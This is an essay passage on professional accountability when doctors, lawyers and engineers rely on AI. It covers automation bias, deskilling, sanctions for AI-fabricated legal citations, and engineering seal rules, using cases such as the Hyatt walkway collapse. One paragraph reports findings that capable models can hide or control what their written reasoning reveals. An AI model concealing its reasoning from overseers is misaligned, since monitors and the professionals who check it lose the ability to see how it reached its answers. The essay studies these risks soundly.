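Its other results support this only weakly. When the AI was wrong, radiologists adopted its diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time if they saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning may therefore have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept right answers. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, and the benefit to radiologists disappeared in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists who saw a ranked list adopted a wrong top diagnosis 63% to 80%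 of the time. A list that looks like a careful doctor's notes may give the impression that somebody has already considered the alternatives.

Citations can mislead in a similar way. In the dermatology study, physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. Their judgments were useful, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians saw support and 65.8% of the others. But when a physician's own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, physicians kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if they didn't. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly vary the quality of the sources. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians mistook sources that were merely on the same topic for evidence that the AI's answer was correct.

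Jabbour's team tried explaining the AI's diagnoses by highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced them. When the model was biased, these parts could be irrelevant to the disease, so a clinician who looked closely might have realised that something was wrong. But clinicians who saw the biased model's diagnoses with these explanations were still 9.1 points less accurate than without AI, hardly better than the 11.3-point loss without explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) likewise describes the explanations as failing to eliminate the harm.

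*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that found explanations reduce misplaced trust when checking them is easier than solving the problem from scratch. An explanation that uses the standard carboplatin formula meets this condition, but one based on genetic markers and past blood counts does not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its advice becomes harder to corroborate, so they rely on it most when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

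Doctors may also take an AI's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models can increasingly solve hard problems without showing any reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute was concerned with detecting dangerous behaviour, not medical advice. But if a model can find an answer without writing out its steps, any steps it does write may have had little to do with that answer.

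A doctor can still compare each stated reason with the patient's record or a published trial, and reasons that hold up support the advice however the model arrived at it. But she can't assume that the list is complete, so the advice could be wrong even if every stated reason is true. For example, a system might recommend too little fluid for a sepsis patient because it used an outdated body weight, while its explanation mentions only blood pressure and kidney results.

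Another approach is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that it can't influence their first opinion. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it may lead to worse decisions when the AI is better than the doctor. In the general medicine trial, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. People who have committed to a wrong answer may be reluctant to give it up.

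### Losing the skill to check

Doctors who use AI every day may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors then used the system for some colonoscopies but not others, and the researchers looked only at those done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

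Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A drop of six percentage points within months would be alarming if AI had caused it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to AI, so the patients examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas. The centres also went from 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more.

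Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. Randomised trials generally show that such systems increase detection, so something else had probably changed too. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the system to highlight something, a habit they could perhaps break within weeks. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then have them all work without it.

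In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks in an unfamiliar programming library with or without access to an AI assistant. Those with access scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The study covered a single short session and did not test experts using skills they already had, but it suggests that people can finish work with AI without learning what they would need to check it.

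Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Few surgeons can read a pathology slide, but patients are safe because pathologists can. The loss matters if the doctor is the safeguard against the AI's errors. Suppose a doctor's accuracy at reading X-rays falls from 80% to 70%, while the AI's stays at 95%. If their errors are independent, then in every 1,000 X-rays, the disagreements in which she is right fall from 40 to 35, and those in which the AI is right rise from 190 to 285. To correct more errors than she introduces, she must now be more than eight times as likely to overrule the AI in a disagreement when it is wrong as when it is right, up from 4.75 times before.

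She and the hospital might not notice the decline. As long as she usually accepts the AI's answers, the department's results will look good and may even improve. Her errors would show only when the AI failed or was unavailable, or if the hospital tested her without it.

Younger doctors could be affected more, because they may never acquire the skill. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans without help has seen many ways a normal scan can look abnormal. One who has always seen the AI's marks first may know far less about what it tends to miss. Hospitals could have trainees record their own reading of some scans before they see the AI's. This would take extra time, but patients would still get the benefit of the AI's reading, and the hospital would find out how well its trainees can read scans on their own.

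## What does a lawyer's signature vouch for?

Doctors often have no quick way to check an AI system's diagnosis, but a lawyer needs only one search to find out whether a case exists. Judges therefore have little patience with lawyers who file citations an AI system invented. US federal courts didn't need a new rule to penalize them, because lawyers already had to sign what they filed.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that it has no improper purpose, that its factual claims and denials have a basis, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a "nonfrivolous argument" for changing it. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

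A lawyer who signs a court paper vouches for having made a reasonable inquiry before signing. The signature doesn't certify that the argument is right. In most contested cases the judge rejects one side's argument, and nobody penalizes the lawyer who signed it. But an honest belief isn't enough without the inquiry. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), a publisher planted small errors in its directories to catch copyists, then accused a rival of copying ten of them. A judge's law clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten entries contained no error. The Supreme Court upheld a sanction against the publisher for signing court papers without making a reasonable inquiry.

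The signer can't pass this duty to anyone else. In a 1989 decision quoted in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025), the Supreme Court wrote that a signer represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment". But the committee that drafted the 1983 version of Rule 11 noted that what counts as a reasonable inquiry may depend on how much time the signer had and whether he relied on another lawyer. A judge who finds a violation can also decline to impose a sanction, and any sanction must be no more severe than deterrence requires.

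### Competence, supervision and Opinion 512

Rule 11 covers only what lawyers present to a court. The rest of their work falls under professional conduct rules, which most US states base on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organisation. These rules require lawyers to be competent, and those who manage or supervise others must make reasonable efforts to ensure that colleagues, assistants and outside services meet the same standards.

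The ABA's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory. Lawyers must understand reasonably well what a tool can and can't do, but they needn't become AI experts. Managers should set clear policies on its use and train their staff. Before filing anything in court, lawyers must check the AI's citations and correct any misstatements of law or fact.

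For other work, the committee said the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Its example is a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read all the others before relying on their summaries.

The committee didn't say how large the smaller set should be, but its size matters a great deal. If she reads 100 contracts and finds no errors in their summaries, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, about 60 of the summaries for another 2,000 contracts would be wrong.

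### The fabricated citations

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which Roberto Mata sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without reading the cases it cited. When the judge asked for copies, they filed text that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and found bad faith partly because they had stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers reported being unable to find them.

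In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court heard two such matters together. In a homelessness claim against a London council, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases. In a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even if somebody else did the research.

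The warnings didn't stop the problem. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reported that a barrister's tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by late October 2026. The next month, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting *The Guardian*, reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited to the High Court an imaginary precedent that had apparently come from an AI response to an internet search.

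Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court papers. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly figure fell from 462 at the start of the year to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI. He doesn't consider the total large, although it includes only falsehoods that somebody noticed and a court discussed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) attributed about 60% of the US cases in June to people representing themselves and 40% to lawyers.

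Penalties vary widely. Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Ohio held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline. In August, Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026), sitting in Delaware's federal court, only warned a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, partly because the lawyer understood how serious the lapse was. Lawyers who hide what happened are treated more harshly. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a federal government lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and didn't mention AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour.

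Lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they used AI. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court referred a lawyer to its disciplinary counsel over two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that she denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief and couldn't explain where the citations came from. The court didn't settle whether she had used AI, because the answer wouldn't have changed her duty to check them.

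Accountability is easy to justify here because a lawyer can look up a case in a legal database without any of the obstacles the sepsis doctor faces. Opposing counsel will probably look it up too, so they are likely to find the error.

Even this check depends on the database being right. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library, the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, initially added the fake decision's full text and linked its citations, then removed the text within days. Relying on a reputable reference work can be reasonable even when the work is wrong. In January 2026 a federal court in California declined to sanction a lawyer over a non-existent case that had come from Bloomberg Law, another research service. According to Charlotin's database, the court found that the lawyer had been neither reckless nor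 dishonest.

### The lawyer who signs at the last minute

In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware considered a brief that cited authorities AI had invented. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers in violation of professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the district who appears alongside lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

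Rule 11 has no exception for local counsel, as Richmond points out, and this judge didn't create one in the conduct rules. The brief's late arrival seems to have affected the penalty but not the finding that the local counsel broke the rules. His willingness to take responsibility may have mattered as much as the lateness.

Suppose a brief citing 30 cases reaches local counsel an hour before the deadline. At two minutes each, he has just enough time to confirm that all 30 exist, but reading them at 15 minutes each would take seven and a half hours. The short notice is therefore a fair excuse for overlooking a subtle misreading of a case, but a poor one for failing to notice that a case doesn't exist. He could also ask for more time or refuse to sign.

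Sparing him a fine has a drawback, because local counsel who expect leniency have less reason to insist on seeing briefs early. But a finding of misconduct has consequences even without a fine, since lawyers often have to disclose such findings when they apply to appear in another court.

### Real cases, wrongly described

A citation to a real case can still mislead the court if the brief misdescribes the case. In January 2026, plaintiffs in Delaware's Court of Chancery filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with AI. The other side reported fictitious citations and fabricated quotations, and the lawyer filed a correction the next day. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that he had removed quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. One case was described as being about how fiduciaries' financial interests align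 with those of the organisations they serve, but it was about using company money for personal benefit.

The lawyer had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In July, Will wrote that counsel couldn't meet the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". According to Brinsa, she ordered the lawyer in November to pay $2,500 himself. She spared his firm, which would normally share responsibility, because it had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so he almost certainly knew of the risk.

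Specialist research tools make this kind of error too. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested tools from the main US legal publishers. These tools retrieve real legal documents before writing an answer, which should make invented cases rarer. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The hallucination rate was about 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

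Those rates don't show how often a lawyer would get a bad answer today. The researchers ran the tests in 2024, on much weaker models, and some of the roughly 200 questions were meant to mislead the models. For example, the researchers asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, though she had joined the majority.

The fall in Charlotin's figures doesn't prove that misdescriptions are becoming rarer. Of 50 entries in his database dated 9 to 23 January 2026, 17 involved misrepresented material, and in 16 of those the court papers also contained something fabricated. Courts may mostly discover misdescriptions after a fake case has made them suspicious. If AI stops inventing cases but still misreads real ones, fewer briefs will contain a fake case to alert the court.

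Even a low error rate can make a long brief likely to contain an error. Suppose a tool misdescribes 2% of the cases it cites, and its errors are independent. The chance that a brief citing 40 cases contains at least one misdescription is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If the brief contains exactly one, a lawyer who spot-checks five of the 40 cases at random has a one in eight chance of finding it.

She can still find it by reading all 40 cases, as lawyers are trained to do, though this may take more than a day and use up much of the time that AI saved in drafting. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. A brief can meet the requirement that its authorities exist without anyone reading any of the judgments.

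### Documents that no lawyer reads

Lawyers have accepted for more than a decade that some of their work is too large to check item by item. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A large company may have millions of emails. A lawyer must sign discovery responses after a reasonable inquiry, under a rule similar to Rule 11, which doesn't apply to discovery.

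In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark a sample of the documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses their decisions to rank the rest. The lawyers then review the highly ranked documents and correct the software's mistakes, which it learns from. When further rounds turn up few new relevant documents, the lawyers stop. Most of the collection goes into a discard pile that nobody reads in full.

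The lawyers then draw a random sample from the discard pile to estimate how many relevant documents they missed. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. The software selects 100,000, and lawyers confirm that 80,000 of these are relevant. From the remaining 900,000, they read a random sample of 2,400 and find 48 relevant documents, or 2%. If the same share holds for the whole pile, it contains about 18,000 relevant documents. The review's recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is therefore 80,000 out of an estimated 98,000, or about 82%.

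Another random sample would give a slightly different answer. With a sample of 2,400 documents, the margin of error on the 2% is roughly 0.6 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, so recall is probably between 78% and 86%. Reading more documents would narrow this range. The number of documents sampled affects the width of the range far more than the total number in the pile does.

The federal court in Manhattan was the first US court to approve the method, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case involving about three million emails. The two sides agreed in principle to use the software but disagreed about how. Judge Andrew Peck approved a plan in which lawyers would train the software over several rounds and then examine a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents. The plaintiffs objected that the company's lawyers couldn't certify that the result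 was complete. Peck replied that no lawyer could honestly do so for such a large collection, whatever the search method.

Research had also shown that the older methods were worse than lawyers thought. In a 1985 study of about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a train accident, David Blair and M. E. Maron found that lawyers believed their searches had found 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared technology-assisted review with teams of people who read every document. Reviews using the software found an average of 77% of the relevant documents, compared with 59% for the manual reviews, and required people to read only about 2% of the documents.

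An English court also approved the software in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), where both sides wanted to use it on about 3.1 million documents. The judge, Master Matthews, found no evidence that it was less accurate than manual review, and thought it would apply a senior lawyer's judgement more consistently than dozens of junior reviewers could. Manual review would have cost millions of pounds, many times the estimate for the software.

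Courts accepted technology-assisted review because lawyers could measure its results and show them to the other side, and because discovery requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one. An 82% success rate may be good enough for a search of emails, but a lawyer would be sanctioned for filing a brief in which only 82% of the citations were real.

A search with a good recall figure can also miss the most important emails. Suppose the discard pile contains 20 emails that would decide the case. The chance that a random sample of 2,400 includes none of them is about 95%. The lawyer who signed could show that the search was reasonable, but her opponent might still lose the case for lack of those emails.

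### Predictions, strategy and unfamiliar arguments

Much of a lawyer's most valuable advice never reaches a court, so no Rule 11 signature covers it. Suppose a client can accept $400,000 now or spend another $100,000 on a trial that could win her $1 million. An AI system estimates her chance of winning at 60%. Going to trial is worth $500,000 on average (60% of $1 million, minus the $100,000 cost), so she should refuse the offer. If her chance is really 45%, a trial is worth only $350,000, so she should accept.

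A lawyer can't look up a client's true chance of winning at trial. If a system gives the client a 60% chance and she loses, that doesn't prove the prediction wrong, because about four in ten clients with that chance would lose. The lawyer could validate the system by checking whether clients it gave a 60% chance won about 60% of the time. But most cases settle, so the check would cover only the minority that reach trial, which may be unlike the rest.

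Opinion 512 deals with this kind of advice mainly by limiting how lawyers use AI tools. The committee said lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. They may also need to tell a client if they are using AI to evaluate the likely outcome of a case. The client can then ask questions, but she is usually less able than the lawyer to judge the answers.

Strategy is even harder to assess afterwards. If an AI system recommends dropping a claim because the judge has rejected similar ones, the lawyer can read those rulings, but nobody will find out what would have happened if she had kept the claim. Many US states don't hold lawyers liable for a reasonable tactical decision that turns out badly. The lawyer may have to explain how she reached the decision, and "the system recommended it" would be as weak an explanation from her as from a doctor.

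Lawyers sometimes sign arguments that are beyond their expertise. Suppose AI drafts a patent brief that depends on a new argument about how a protein folds. The lawyer can confirm that every case and scientific paper exists and supports the sentence that cites it, and still not know whether the argument is sound. Rule 11 doesn't require her to be a biochemist, and she can ask one, as patent lawyers routinely do. The other side will also have experts looking for mistakes, a safeguard that the sepsis patient doesn't have. But if the experts on both sides can't follow the argument either, then by signing she can vouch for little more than the sources and her own good faith.

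## What does an engineer's seal certify when software did the calculation?

A US engineer signs the finished plans for a bridge and stamps them with a personal seal. The seal certifies that she controlled the work while it was under way, whereas a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that he made a reasonable inquiry before filing it.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes model rules for its members, the licensing boards of all US states and territories, to adopt. Its *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. Under its *Model Rules* (2022), the seal certifies that the engineer did the work herself or was in responsible charge of it. The client must have come directly to her or her firm. She must have supervised the preparation of the plans, contributed to them before they were complete,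 reviewed the final version and made any changes it needed. She may seal only work within her competence.

Missouri's statute, reproduced by FindLaw, requires an engineer to prepare or personally supervise every document she seals, and makes her personally responsible for its contents. Missouri courts have described sealing plans she neither prepared nor supervised as a misdemeanour. Without such a rule, an unlicensed company could sell engineering by paying a licensed engineer to stamp it. The state's regulation, Missouri Secretary of State's *Supervision* (2026), therefore excludes engineers employed solely to review and approve an unlicensed person's plans. The engineer must also know enough about the design decisions to answer questions about them herself. Someone who sees only the finished drawings may not know which loads the designers considered or why they rejected a safer arrangement.

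### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The state licensing board later revoked the licences of two engineers, Daniel Duncan and Jack Gillum, and their firm's certificate. They appealed. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Judge Smith (1988) described how the design had gone wrong.

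The walkways crossed the lobby at the second and fourth floors, one directly above the other. In the original design, both hung from the roof on the same six steel rods. Havens Steel, the company making the steelwork, found this hard to fabricate and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and another to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

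The change doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections. Suppose two people are hanging from a rope, each gripping it with their own hands. If the lower person holds on to the upper person's legs instead, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands must support both of them. The walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds. If each walkway's weight was shared equally among its six connections, each connection in the original design had to support about 11,800 pounds. The change raised that to about 23,700 pounds for each fourth-floor connection, not counting the weight of people on the walkways.

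The National Bureau of Standards, which investigated the collapse, found that the connections as originally designed would have had only 60% of the capacity the building code required, and that those actually built had 31%.

Duncan, the project engineer, testified that he expected Havens to design the connections. He didn't say so on his drawings, which also left out loads Havens would have needed. Havens reasonably took the connections on the drawings to be finished designs, so no engineer worked out whether they were strong enough. When a technician at Duncan's own firm asked about the change to two rods, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same". He also assured an architect that the new arrangement was sound, without having done the necessary calculations.

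The firm had another chance to find the error when part of the lobby's roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

Gillum had put his seal on the structural drawings. He argued that engineers customarily rely on steel fabricators to design connections, and that he couldn't be responsible for people he had no authority over. Smith held that this custom, which can be a strong defence in an ordinary negligence claim, was irrelevant because the statute made the engineer responsible for the connections no matter who designed them. Gillum could have attached a statement disclaiming responsibility for particular documents, but he hadn't.

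The court also held that the engineers could have lost their licences even if the walkways had never fallen. The licensing case depended on gross negligence, which meant "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The purpose of discipline was to protect the public. Unlike a patient suing a doctor, the licensing board did not have to prove harm or causation.

Duncan and Gillum failed to check something they could have checked with a sketch and a few minutes' arithmetic, so their case is of little use for judging an engineer who tries to check a design and can't. But if an engineer cannot delegate a duty to a fabricator, she probably cannot delegate it to software either.

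### Hartford and Sleipner

The Hyatt engineers skipped a calculation. In two other well-known failures, the engineers had detailed computer calculations, but the model they had given the computer was wrong.

The Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut had a 300-by-360-foot steel roof made of thousands of bars joined into a deep grid. The roof collapsed under snow early on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 people had left a basketball game. Nobody was hurt. The engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates investigated for the city and found that some bars along the top edges had been overloaded by 852%.

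Those bars were in compression, and a slender bar in compression can buckle sideways long before the steel itself crushes. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler worked out the load at which this happens:

P = π²EI/L²

Here E is the material's stiffness, I depends on the shape of the cross-section, and L is the length between braces. The designers had assumed braces every 15 feet, but the outer bars had effective braces only every 30 feet. Doubling L divides the buckling load by four. An engineer could have found the error by comparing the model with the drawings, measuring the longest unbraced bar, and putting its length into Euler's formula.

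Other faults contributed, and investigators disagreed about which part failed first. A second consultant blamed twisting of the bars, and a third, working for the architect's insurer, blamed a weld. But during construction, the roof had sagged about twice as much as the computer analysis predicted, a warning sign that took no theory to recognize. The engineers replied that some difference between theory and reality was to be expected.

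Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform with a huge base of hollow concrete cells. On 23 August 1991, builders were lowering the base in a fjord near Stavanger to test it when a wall cracked and water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it. Everyone aboard escaped, but the base sank and broke up on the bottom. The total loss was about $700 million.

The designers had used a finite element model, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces in each. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF found that the pieces were badly shaped where the cell walls met, so the model underestimated the shear force in the walls by 47%. (Shear is the force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next.) The steel reinforcement there was also poorly anchored. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the depth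 of about 65 metres at which the wall had failed.

A hand calculation could have exposed the error in the shear force. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater presses on each square metre of wall with a force of about 650 kilonewtons. Suppose a strip of wall one metre high spans 4 metres between its supports. The total force on the strip is 650 × 4, or 2,600 kilonewtons, and each end carries half of it, about 1,300. A model that underestimated the shear force by 47% would give about 690. An engineer could see that this was only about half the correct figure without knowing how the program worked.

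Hand calculation also saved the project. Instead of waiting for new computer results, the builders designed most of the replacement by hand, much as they had designed platforms twenty years earlier. The replacement was in place by 1993.

### How engineers came to trust software

Few engineers could follow a finite element program line by line, and a large model may require solving millions of equations at once. Engineers still rely on these programs, and they use several kinds of checks to catch different errors.

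Engineers validate a program by running it on problems with known answers. NAFEMS, an international association for engineering analysis, publishes standard test problems. In one, the engineer has to calculate the stress at a particular point on an elliptical plate with a hole in it, and the right answer is 92.7 megapascals. If a program gives 60, either the program is faulty or the user has divided the plate into too few pieces. These tests can't show that an engineer has modelled her own structure correctly. The program used for Sleipner was standard and solved the equations it was given.

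Estimates like the one for the Sleipner wall are better at catching mistakes in a particular model. Even an estimate that might be 20% off can expose an answer that is half what it should be.

Safety margins absorb some of the errors that remain. US engineers designing in steel commonly multiply a building's own weight by 1.2 and the load from its occupants by 1.6, then count on only 90% of the steel's strength. A beam that carries 50 kilonewtons of each kind of load, or 100 in total, therefore needs a nominal strength of (60 + 80)/0.9, or about 156 kilonewtons. If the software underestimates both loads by 20%, the engineer provides a strength of about 124, and the beam still holds. If the software is 47% too low, as at Sleipner, the engineer provides only about 82, and the beam fails. Even the smaller error uses up margin intended for weak steel or an unusually crowded floor.

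For important structures, another engineer repeats part of the work. In Germany, a licensed checking engineer (*Prüfingenieur*), independent of the designer and the builder, examines the structural calculations for larger or more difficult buildings before construction, and often does separate calculations for comparison. UK rules for highway structures require a more independent check for more difficult designs. Another engineer from the same team can check a simple structure, but a separate organisation must check a complex or unusual one.

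A checker is most useful when she starts from the drawings rather than the designer's model. At Hartford, the model included braces that were missing from the drawings. A second engineer who built a new model from the drawings would have had to ask about those braces, whereas rerunning the designer's model on a different program would have given much the same wrong answer.

### What engineering bodies say about AI

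The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership organisation, has an ethics board that gives opinions on invented cases. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns an environmental engineer whose mentor, who had always reviewed her work, has retired. She therefore uses AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and produce plans for changes to the site.

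She checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lack safety features required by local regulations. The board accepted that the report had remained under her direction and control, but criticised her for uploading the client's confidential information and leaving out technical citations. It held that her use of the plans was unethical because she had sealed them without maintaining responsible charge. She had no duty to tell the client she had used AI unless her contract required it, but the board favoured disclosure when AI contributes substantially.

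The opinion relies on an NSPE definition of responsible charge that excludes reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design. Under a strict reading, an engineer who only checked an AI-generated design afterwards might not be in responsible charge, however careful the check. The board did not adopt that reading. It compared AI to an engineering intern and said the engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them.

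A Missouri case suggests that a thorough review can sometimes be enough for an engineer to seal plans he joined late. An architect had refused to seal his plans for a warehouse until he was paid, so the builder hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, to finish them. Bird modified the plans, did structural calculations and sealed every page. The licensing board suspended him for three years because he hadn't supervised the architect. Judge Wolff (2008), in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers*, reversed the decision, holding that the law did not require an engineer to supervise another licensed professional. The ruling doesn't help much with AI, which has no licence and so is closer to an unlicensed drafter. The legislature has since reworded the statute.

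The NCEES rules also let an engineer take over a colleague's unfinished design if she redoes all the professional services, including the calculations and the research into building codes, but not the drafting. If boards applied this rule to AI, an engineer could lawfully seal a design she had no part in creating, but the AI would have saved her little more than the drafting.

Most guidance from licensing boards applies existing duties to AI without changing them. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software. Engineers must review its output and may not use it to take on projects outside their existing competence. *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from Alberta's regulator, APEGA, says that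 engineers' ethical and professional obligations still apply when they use AI. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) holds AI-assisted work to the same safety standards as traditional work and leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer.

NCEES's 2025 position statement is more specific about checking. Under it, engineers must perform independent checks before using AI output, and the results should be verifiable, with documented methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its engineers in January 2026. In its covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), the board noted that Idaho had not adopted the statement as law.

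North Carolina's licensing board has set the most demanding test. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program", to control the data that goes into the system, and to keep records of what it produces.

It is unclear what reproducing the output means for a design. If an AI system has searched millions of possible layouts for a roof, an engineer can't be expected to arrive at the same one without it. She may still be able to show by conventional methods that the roof is strong enough, which is what matters for public safety. But under the guidelines, she should also be able to fully understand and replicate the AI's results, so the board may have meant more than checking the roof's strength.

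The Florida Board of Professional Engineers has asked whether an engineer can truly review and approve something an algorithm produced. She clearly can for a routine beam, but the question is harder for a structure unlike anything she has designed before.

### Designs with no simple approximation

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to design the lightest steel roof that will cover a stadium. The system returns a design with 3,000 bars in an irregular web, unlike any roof she has seen.

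Some of the old checks still work. Whatever the shape of the roof, its supports must carry its whole weight and the snow on it. If these come to 20,000 kilonewtons and the vertical forces at the supports add up to only 14,000, something is wrong. The engineer can also analyse the design with ordinary structural software, which calculates the forces in the bars from the laws of mechanics and doesn't depend on how the AI chose them. The sepsis doctor has no comparable way to calculate what a smaller dose of fluid will do to her patient.

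But the total load can be right while individual bars are dangerously overloaded. In a regular roof, the engineer can estimate the force in a typical bar by treating the whole roof as a deep beam. In an irregular web, neighbouring bars may carry very different forces, and she may not know whether 40 or 400 kilonewtons is plausible for a given bar. The software can apply Euler's formula to all 3,000 bars, but if the model includes a brace that the real roof lacks, she is much less likely to notice the error than in a regular roof.

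A search for the lightest design also tends to remove spare strength. If three floor beams need strengths of 60, 75 and 100, an engineer will often give all three a strength of 100 because that is simpler to build. The first two then have spare strength if their loads were underestimated. An AI system told to save steel would make each beam only as strong as its calculated load requires.

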